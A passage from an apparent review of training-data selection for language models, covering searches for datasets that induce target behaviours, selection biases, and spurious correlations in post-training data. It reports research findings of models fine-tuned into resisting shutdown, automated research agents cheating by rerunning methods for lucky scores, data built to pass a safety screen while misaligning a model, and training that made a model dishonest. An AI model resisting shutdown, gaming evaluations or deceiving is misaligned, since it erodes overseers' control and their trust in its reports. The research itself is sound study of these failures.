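Four methods supplied candidate datasets. An evolutionary search repeatedly revised short descriptions of datasets and tested about 190,000 datasets written from them. Dataset policy gradient trained a generator for each behaviour. A third method had a model with the target trait rewrite answers in existing data. The fourth, logit-linear selection, picked existing examples.

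A long search will find datasets that exploit a judge's mistakes. Ye and colleagues therefore used a small open model as the judge during the search and different, stronger models to rescore the results. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 passed:

| Method | Candidates | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 2,967 | 2,235 | 75% |
| Dataset policy gradient | 2,048 | 882 | 43% |
| Rewriting, two versions | 4,096 | 3,454 | 84% |
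| Logit-linear selection | 8 | 4 | 50% |

More than half of the rejected datasets had already failed to raise the behaviour according to the original judge. Of the 7,538 datasets that the separate judge could have rejected, there were only 511, or about 7%, in which it did not find a sufficient increase. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.96 across all the candidates. The search therefore does not seem to have exploited the original judge's grading of behaviour very much, although the two judges could share some errors.

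Dataset policy gradient did show clear overoptimisation. It needs a differentiable objective, so the researchers replaced the judge's score with a measure of how much more probability the model assigned to sample answers showing the behaviour than to neutral ones. This measure rose throughout training for all eight behaviours. The behaviour itself peaked early, between steps 20 and 50 in seven cases, and then declined. For one behaviour, a preference for academic careers, the judge's score fell from a peak of 0.163 to 0.077 at step 100.

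The researchers kept the generator from the step with the best judged score. Each score was an average over only three datasets, so the best one was partly due to luck. When they drew 256 new datasets from each chosen generator, the average score was lower for every behaviour.

Separate judges give no protection if the search also optimises against the final check. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that data optimised against a safety screen can pass the screen and still misalign a model.

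### Which effects held up

Judging the same answers twice cannot show whether an effect would appear in another model, so Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each dataset. In 72% of cases, the dataset raised the behaviour in all five. The share was 84% when all three predicting models had identified the dataset's effect and 53% when none had. The less obvious effects were therefore more likely to depend on which model was fine-tuned.

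These figures probably overstate how much the particular data mattered, because the test compared each trained model only with the same model before training. The researchers later found that fine-tuning on ordinary data was enough to pass this test for some behaviours. For a follow-up collection of 6,915 datasets and 18 behaviours, they trained 40 models on random samples of an ordinary instruction dataset and required a score more than three standard deviations above those models' average.

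The researchers fine-tuned the same small model again on each of 540 datasets from the new collection. Even under the stricter rule, only 66% passed a second time. The old and new scores had a correlation of 0.96, so strong effects recurred reliably. Most of the datasets that failed had scored close to the threshold in the first run, where a little luck was enough to pass.

Of the datasets that reproduced their target behaviour, 96% also raised at least one of the other 17 behaviours, and the average was four. Some behaviours appeared almost regardless of the target. For example, 71% of datasets made the model resist shutdown more. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning makes the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown instead of giving a disclaimer. When they excluded the three most common behaviours, 84% of the datasets still raised at least one other behaviour.

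Measuring only the target behaviour therefore misses most of what a search has changed, and makes the data's effects look harder to predict than they are. For 44% of the 540 datasets, none of the three predicting models named the target, but this fell to 28% when any behaviour the dataset induced counted as correct.

### How well people and models predicted the effects

Ye and colleagues showed machine learning researchers datasets from the original collection and asked which of the eight behaviours each dataset would induce. The 21 participants who passed an attention check made 168 predictions about 64 datasets, and 63% of these predictions named a behaviour that the dataset did induce. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because most datasets induced several behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, was right 86% of the time.

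The model did outperform the human researchers, but its 86% score overstates how discerning it was. When it did not name the target behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets induced. Giving that answer every time would have been enough to beat the researchers. If only the target behaviour counts as correct, the model was right 57% of the time and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

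### Automated researchers that choose training data

An outer loop can also consist of AI agents that decide what to try next. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes such a system at Anthropic. For each of ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy, five Claude agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. The agents chose the training data and the training method. Almost all built their training examples from the target model's own answers and simple labelling rules, because the human researchers had banned data from stronger models.

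The agents optimised three to five benchmarks for each problem. Their score was the geometric mean of the improvements, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The test questions and an additional benchmark were hidden from them. For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise.

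Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer a clean test of the methods they chose. They tested those with Petri, an audit in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the result. The chosen methods beat the untrained model on almost every problem and conversation length, which is good evidence that the gains went beyond the benchmarks. However, the agents changed both the data and the training methods, and in an experiment that restricted one or the other, the training objective mattered more than the data.

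The search still had side effects and took advantage of luck. Scores on a test of following precise instructions fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The system checked for lost abilities, but the test was too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. A monitor also found 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, an agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a better score.

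In another experiment, the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, could change only the training data. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so there was no separate audit to rule out the problem Kutasov and colleagues found with training on test-like data.

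## How does selection change the make-up of a dataset and teach unwanted traits?

Keeping the top-scoring examples changes the mix of the training set. Scores depend on length, style and topic as well as usefulness, so the selected data can differ from the pool in ways the developer did not intend, and the model learns from those differences too.

### How a small bias becomes a large shift

Suppose 20% of a pool consists of long answers, and length adds one standard deviation to an answer's score without making the answer more useful. If the other answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the long answers' scores have a mean of 1. The cut-off for the top 5% of the pool is then a score of about 2. About 15.9% of the long answers pass it, compared with 2.3% of the others. These groups are 3.2% and 1.8% of the pool, so long answers make up about 64% of the selected data.

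| Share of the pool kept | Long answers in the subset |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 20% | 46% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 1% | 77% |

The same arithmetic applies to any feature that raises the score. If answers with bullet points score one standard deviation higher, most examples in a training set made from the top 5% will contain bullet points. Similarly, a score that favours one school subject will select mostly examples from that subject, and a score that favours hard examples will select few easy ones.

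Near-duplicates have almost the same score, so they tend to be selected or rejected together. If a pool of 100,000 examples contains a group of 500 near-duplicates, a random 5% of the pool would include about 25 of them, while the top 5% by score will usually include nearly all or nearly none. All 500 would make up a tenth of the selected data.

### Which way length shifts

Gradient scores tend to favour short responses. *LESS* attributes this to averaging, since the gradients of many tokens partly cancel out. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), which looks for the training examples that most weaken a model's safety, adds another cause. A model trained mostly on long responses assigns a low probability to stopping early, so the marker that ends a short response has a high loss. If this marker has a loss of 6 and every other token a loss of 1, the average loss is 2.7 for a three-token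 response and 1.05 for a 100-token one. Larger losses produce larger gradients, so the shortest responses ranked as the most dangerous, whether or not they did the most harm.

Dividing by the size of the gradient reduces this bias toward short examples but may not remove it. The examples *TRIM* selected for school mathematics averaged 446 tokens, about 38% more than those LESS selected using cosine similarity, which includes this division. *LearnAlign* (2025) found the same bias in data selection for reinforcement learning, where plain gradient matching picked much shorter responses and trained a worse model. Its method replaces the size of the gradient with a measure based on how often the model already succeeds at a problem.

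Reward models tend to have the opposite bias and favour longer responses regardless of quality. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, correct for this before using reward models to select pairs. They balance the reward models' training data more evenly between pairs where the longer response won and pairs where the shorter one did, and they subtract a penalty proportional to the difference in length.

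A score that shifts the length of the selected data may still measure something besides length, which can be tested by selecting on length alone. Qi and colleagues found that reward models trained on the longest 10% of pairs did better than those trained on random pairs, but clearly worse than those trained on pairs chosen by their margin rule. Length might therefore explain some, but not all, of the rule's advantage over random selection.

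Another check is to estimate the effect of length separately. *MADS* (2026) selects instructions partly by how many of a model's neurons they activate, which could simply favour long instructions. In a regression that included both features, the effect was 1.04 for the neuron count and 0.55 for length. The neuron count was therefore more than a proxy for length, though length also mattered.

*ProDS* (2025) tested whether a shift in response length affected the trained model. Its method chose shorter responses from the Alpaca dataset than Instruction-Following Difficulty did, which suited a target set where the preferred responses were 7% shorter. The researchers then rebuilt the subset with the longest responses they could find while keeping the same mix of meanings. Performance hardly changed, so length made little difference in this case.

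### When one task dominates the scores

Selection can shift a dataset's mix of topics because influence scores for different tasks have different scales. In *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used LESS to select data for seven benchmarks at once, with the same number of target examples for each. Average influence was much higher for the exam benchmark MMLU than for the reasoning benchmark BBH, even though MMLU had less in common with the pool.

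LESS ranks each candidate by its highest score on any task, so it selected a disproportionate number of examples for MMLU. These examples did not help Llama-3-8B, which scored 64.7 on MMLU when trained on the 10% of the pool that LESS selected, compared with 64.9 when trained on random data. Its BBH score was three points lower than with random data.

Ranking candidates by raw influence favours tasks on which influences are higher on average. Suppose influences average 0.0009 on MMLU and 0.0001 on programming, both with a standard deviation of 0.0001. A candidate with an influence of 0.0010 on MMLU outranks one with an influence of 0.0004 on programming, even though the first is only one standard deviation above its task's average and the second is three. Dai and colleagues' method, BIDS, corrects for this by subtracting the mean for each target example and dividing by the standard deviation.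 It then selects examples one at a time, choosing the candidate whose influence on some target example most exceeds the current subset's average influence on it. This favours tasks that are underrepresented in the subset.

With 10% of the pool, BIDS averaged 46.0 over the seven benchmarks, compared with 44.9 for random selection and 44.4 for LESS. About two-thirds of the gain over random selection came from one benchmark, the instruction-following test IFEval. With 15% of the pool, BIDS did slightly worse than random selection on average over the other six benchmarks.

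An average score can also hide a gain in one ability and a loss in another. In the same study, models trained on the 5% of the pool selected by similarity of internal representations scored 52.7 on a programming benchmark, compared with 48.9 for random data, but only 17.2 on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 22.5.

### From the same scores to different subsets

The procedure that turns scores into a subset can strengthen or weaken these shifts. Ranking candidates by how close they are to their nearest target example can fill the whole subset with neighbours of a few targets, while round-robin selection gives every target an equal share. Nayak and colleagues suggest that this concentration is why ranking by closest target did poorly in their experiments.

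Round-robin has weaknesses too. It gives an odd or mislabelled target example as many places as a typical one, and it may fill all of a target's places with near-copies of the same text. One alternative that Nayak and colleagues tested, KNN-KDE, gives less weight to candidates in crowded regions, so that near-duplicates don't take up the budget. Another, unbalanced optimal transport, matches the subset to the target set as a whole but can ignore outliers. Ignoring an outlier helps if it is a mistake, but not if it is the only example of a rare case the developer cares about. When they switched to the Dolci pool, no procedure was consistently best at small or large budgets.

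Graph-based methods also consider how the candidates relate to one another. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) connects training examples by how similar their gradients are. Its method, G2IS, finds the main directions among the target gradients and gives each a share of the selection budget. It starts with an example close to one of these directions, then repeatedly picks the candidate most similar to the last one chosen. It rejects any candidate whose gradient opposes that of an example already selected.

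Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.1 on GSM8K after training on the 1% of the FLAN dataset selected by G2IS, compared with 51.6 for LESS and 51.7 for the full dataset. The comparison has no random baseline. G2IS spreads its budget across gradient directions but does not penalise repetition. Its ban on opposing gradients could also cause problems for safety data, because examples of refusing dangerous requests and of answering harmless ones may have opposing gradients, and a model needs both to learn which requests to refuse.

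### A submodular method that penalises repetition

Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, penalise repetition directly. Their method, QSGS, starts with gradient scores similar to those in LESS. It gives a subset $\mathcal{S}$ the value

$$f(\mathcal{S}) = \sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \mathrm{Rel}(x) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\substack{x, x' \in \mathcal{S} \\ x \neq x'}} w(x,x').$$

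Here $\mathrm{Rel}(x)$ is the sum of a candidate's influence scores over all target examples. The redundancy $w(x,x')$ is 1 plus the cosine similarity of two candidates' gradients, weighted by the learning rate and summed over several checkpoints. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

This function is submodular, which means that an example adds no more value to a large set than it would to a smaller set contained in it. QSGS builds the subset one example at a time, always adding the candidate with the highest value of

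$$\mathrm{Rel}(x) - 2\lambda \sum_{x' \in \mathcal{S}} w(x,x').$$

The 2 is there because the penalty in $f$ counts every pair twice.

For example, suppose candidates P, Q and R have relevances of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.70. Q is nearly a copy of P, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, while R's similarity to P is 0.10. Plain ranking with a budget of two selects P and Q. With one checkpoint, a learning-rate weight of 1 and $\lambda = 0.2$, QSGS also selects P first. Q's value is then 0.88 − 0.4 × 1.98 = 0.09 and R's is 0.70 − 0.4 × 1.10 = 0.26, so QSGS adds R.

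QSGS then looks for parts of the average target gradient that no combination of the selected examples' gradients can reproduce. It prompts a model to write new examples and adds up to ten whose gradients best match the missing parts.

The table shows Llama-2-7B's accuracy on MMLU after training on different shares of a pool of 270,000 examples. LESS here means plain ranking by score.

| Share selected | Random | LESS | QSGS | Gain over LESS |
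|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 45.9 | 46.3 | 48.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.5% | 45.0 | 45.2 | 47.9 | 2.7 |

At the smallest budget, plain ranking lost almost all its advantage over random selection, which fits the idea that repetition does more harm when fewer examples are selected. QSGS also beat LESS at this budget with all three models on all three benchmarks. The average gain was 2.2 points for Llama-2-7B but 0.9 for the stronger Llama-3-8B.

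The penalty accounts for 1.5 points of the 2.7-point gain. In a separate test of the components, plain ranking with the paper's own gradient features scored 45.9, and adding the penalty raised this to 47.4. The synthetic examples added another half point. The remaining 0.7 points, between 45.2 and 45.9, may come from the extra weight that QSGS gives to early checkpoints, or from variation between runs.

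Not every method that encourages variety works. Facility location, another submodular function, rewards a subset for having at least one good match for each target example. With so few targets, about ten selections were enough to match them all, so the later choices were close to random and the method did worse than plain ranking. The penalty also stopped working when the researchers used full-size gradients instead of compressed ones. They think this is because the similarities between such long vectors are nearly all close to zero, leaving almost nothing to penalise.

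### When filtering for quality makes results worse

Filtering for quality can also narrow a dataset. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) tested this in a setting where the selected data does not change a model's weights. Instead, one model reads 20 preference pairs and proposes general principles that explain them, and another turns the principles into a system prompt. The researchers chose the 20 pairs either at random or by the quality scores DEITA's scorer gave the responses.

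The table shows how often a judge preferred the prompted model's answers over a DPO-trained model's answers. PsyCoPref is a dataset of therapy responses. The averages cover five datasets, with the prompt written either as a description of a persona or as a list of rules.

| How they chose the 20 pairs | PsyCoPref, persona | Average, persona | Average, rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
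| Best chosen responses | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Worst chosen responses | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Largest quality gap | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Smallest quality gap | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

With persona prompts, selecting the best responses was much worse than random selection on therapy and secure code, but slightly better on technical questions from Stack Exchange. On therapy, selecting the worst responses did about as badly as selecting the best. This suggests the harm came from taking all the pairs from one end of a scale, which may have left out some of the principles behind the preferences.

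The evidence is limited because random selection lost its advantage when the prompt was a list of rules, and because results from so few pairs vary widely. On a dataset about factual accuracy, the win rate was 0.93 with 20 random pairs and 0.27 with 30. On the therapy dataset, the win rate for random selection never fell below 0.43 at the six sizes tested, so a rate of 0.16 is unlikely to be just bad luck. The experiment is still only indirect evidence about fine-tuning, where datasets are far larger.

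### Minority preferences and rare safety cases

There is little direct evidence on how often selection removes minority preferences or rare safety cases, but if these examples score lower on average, their share of the data could fall sharply. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 examples show a model how to handle a rare emergency, and their scores average one standard deviation below the rest. A random 5% would include about 50 of them, but the top 5% by score would include about four. Such examples could easily score low if the target set contains only everyday requests.

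Some selection rules deliberately remove disagreement between aspects of quality. The method from Zhang, Liu and colleagues uses pairs of responses that are each labelled for one aspect, such as honesty. It estimates how the two responses compare on the other aspects, and keeps the pairs where those estimates agree most strongly with the label. For example, the chosen response in an honesty pair might be more honest but estimated to be worse on three other aspects, with differences of −0.5, −0.4 and −0.2. The pair's preference divergence is the negative of their sum, +1.1. The method keeps the pairs with the most negative values, so it would drop this one.

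Nearly 30% of the examples in UltraFeedback contain a conflict between aspects. The researchers treat these conflicts mainly as errors in the data, and they report better results from 30% of the data than from all of it. But a response can be more honest because it is less pleasing, and a rule that favours examples whose aspects agree would tend to discard the examples that teach this, even if the average win rate rises.

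Small groups of examples can have large effects. The fine-tuning data for Tülu 3, an open model from Ai2, contains about 940,000 prompts, of which only 220 teach the model who made it. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that these 220 were enough to make the model sometimes claim that Ai2 had made other companies' models. By the same reasoning, a selection rule that removes a few hundred examples could stop a model from learning a useful habit.

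### Traits learned from correlations in the data

Murray and colleagues use the term "chunky post-training" for a problem that arises when developers combine many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. The datasets also differ in accidental patterns, which the model learns to use as cues. Their cases concern dataset composition in general and do not involve a scoring rule.

In Tülu 3's data, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, and 85% of those uses come from a single programming dataset. The trained model sometimes wrote code in response to formally worded questions unrelated to programming. A selection rule could strengthen such a link between formal wording and code without anyone noticing. If it kept programming examples at twice the rate of other examples, that dataset's share of the uses of "elucidate" would rise from 85% to 92%.

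Another pattern made the model worse at mathematics. In one of the mathematics datasets, 23% of prompts use LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the others. About 65% of that dataset's responses use SymPy, a software tool that Tülu 3 cannot run. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model used SymPy 50% more often. It made up SymPy's output, often incorrectly, and its answers became less accurate. The habit remained after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

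Murray and colleagues tested cause and effect by changing a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teaches a model to challenge false assumptions. About 250 of the prompts ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. After training on the dataset, the model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the researchers retrained models with fewer of these false-premise questions, or with more similar questions whose premises were true, the models were less likely to reject true claims and still rejected more than 90% of false ones.

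Each example about a false invention is correct, so a quality filter would probably keep it. The problem is the lack of contrasting examples. A difficulty-based rule could make this worse by dropping questions about true inventions as too easy, even though they teach the model when not to object. The model learns the trait from the dataset as a whole, as it does with the weak correlations that LLS exploits.

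Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all learned the accidental patterns that Murray and colleagues compared across sizes. The researchers also found similar failures in commercial models. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that 5 + 8 = 13 and then gave 13 as the correct answer. The researchers could not trace the cause in those models because the training data isn't public. They had been able to do so for Tülu 3, as Goodfire had for behaviours learned from preference data.

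### Business training that made Claude less honest

Training on a useful skill can also teach an unwanted trait. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that training focused on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, in the previous model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8. This case also concerns what went into training rather than a scoring rule. Anthropic does not say whether the training used a fixed dataset, and the card includes no results from a version of the model that differed only in this training.

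Removing the training hurt business performance. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a year, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 at the highest effort setting and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. Opus 4.8 didn't show the earlier model's misaligned behaviour, but scammers fooled it more often and it negotiated worse deals. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business skills while keeping the model honest.
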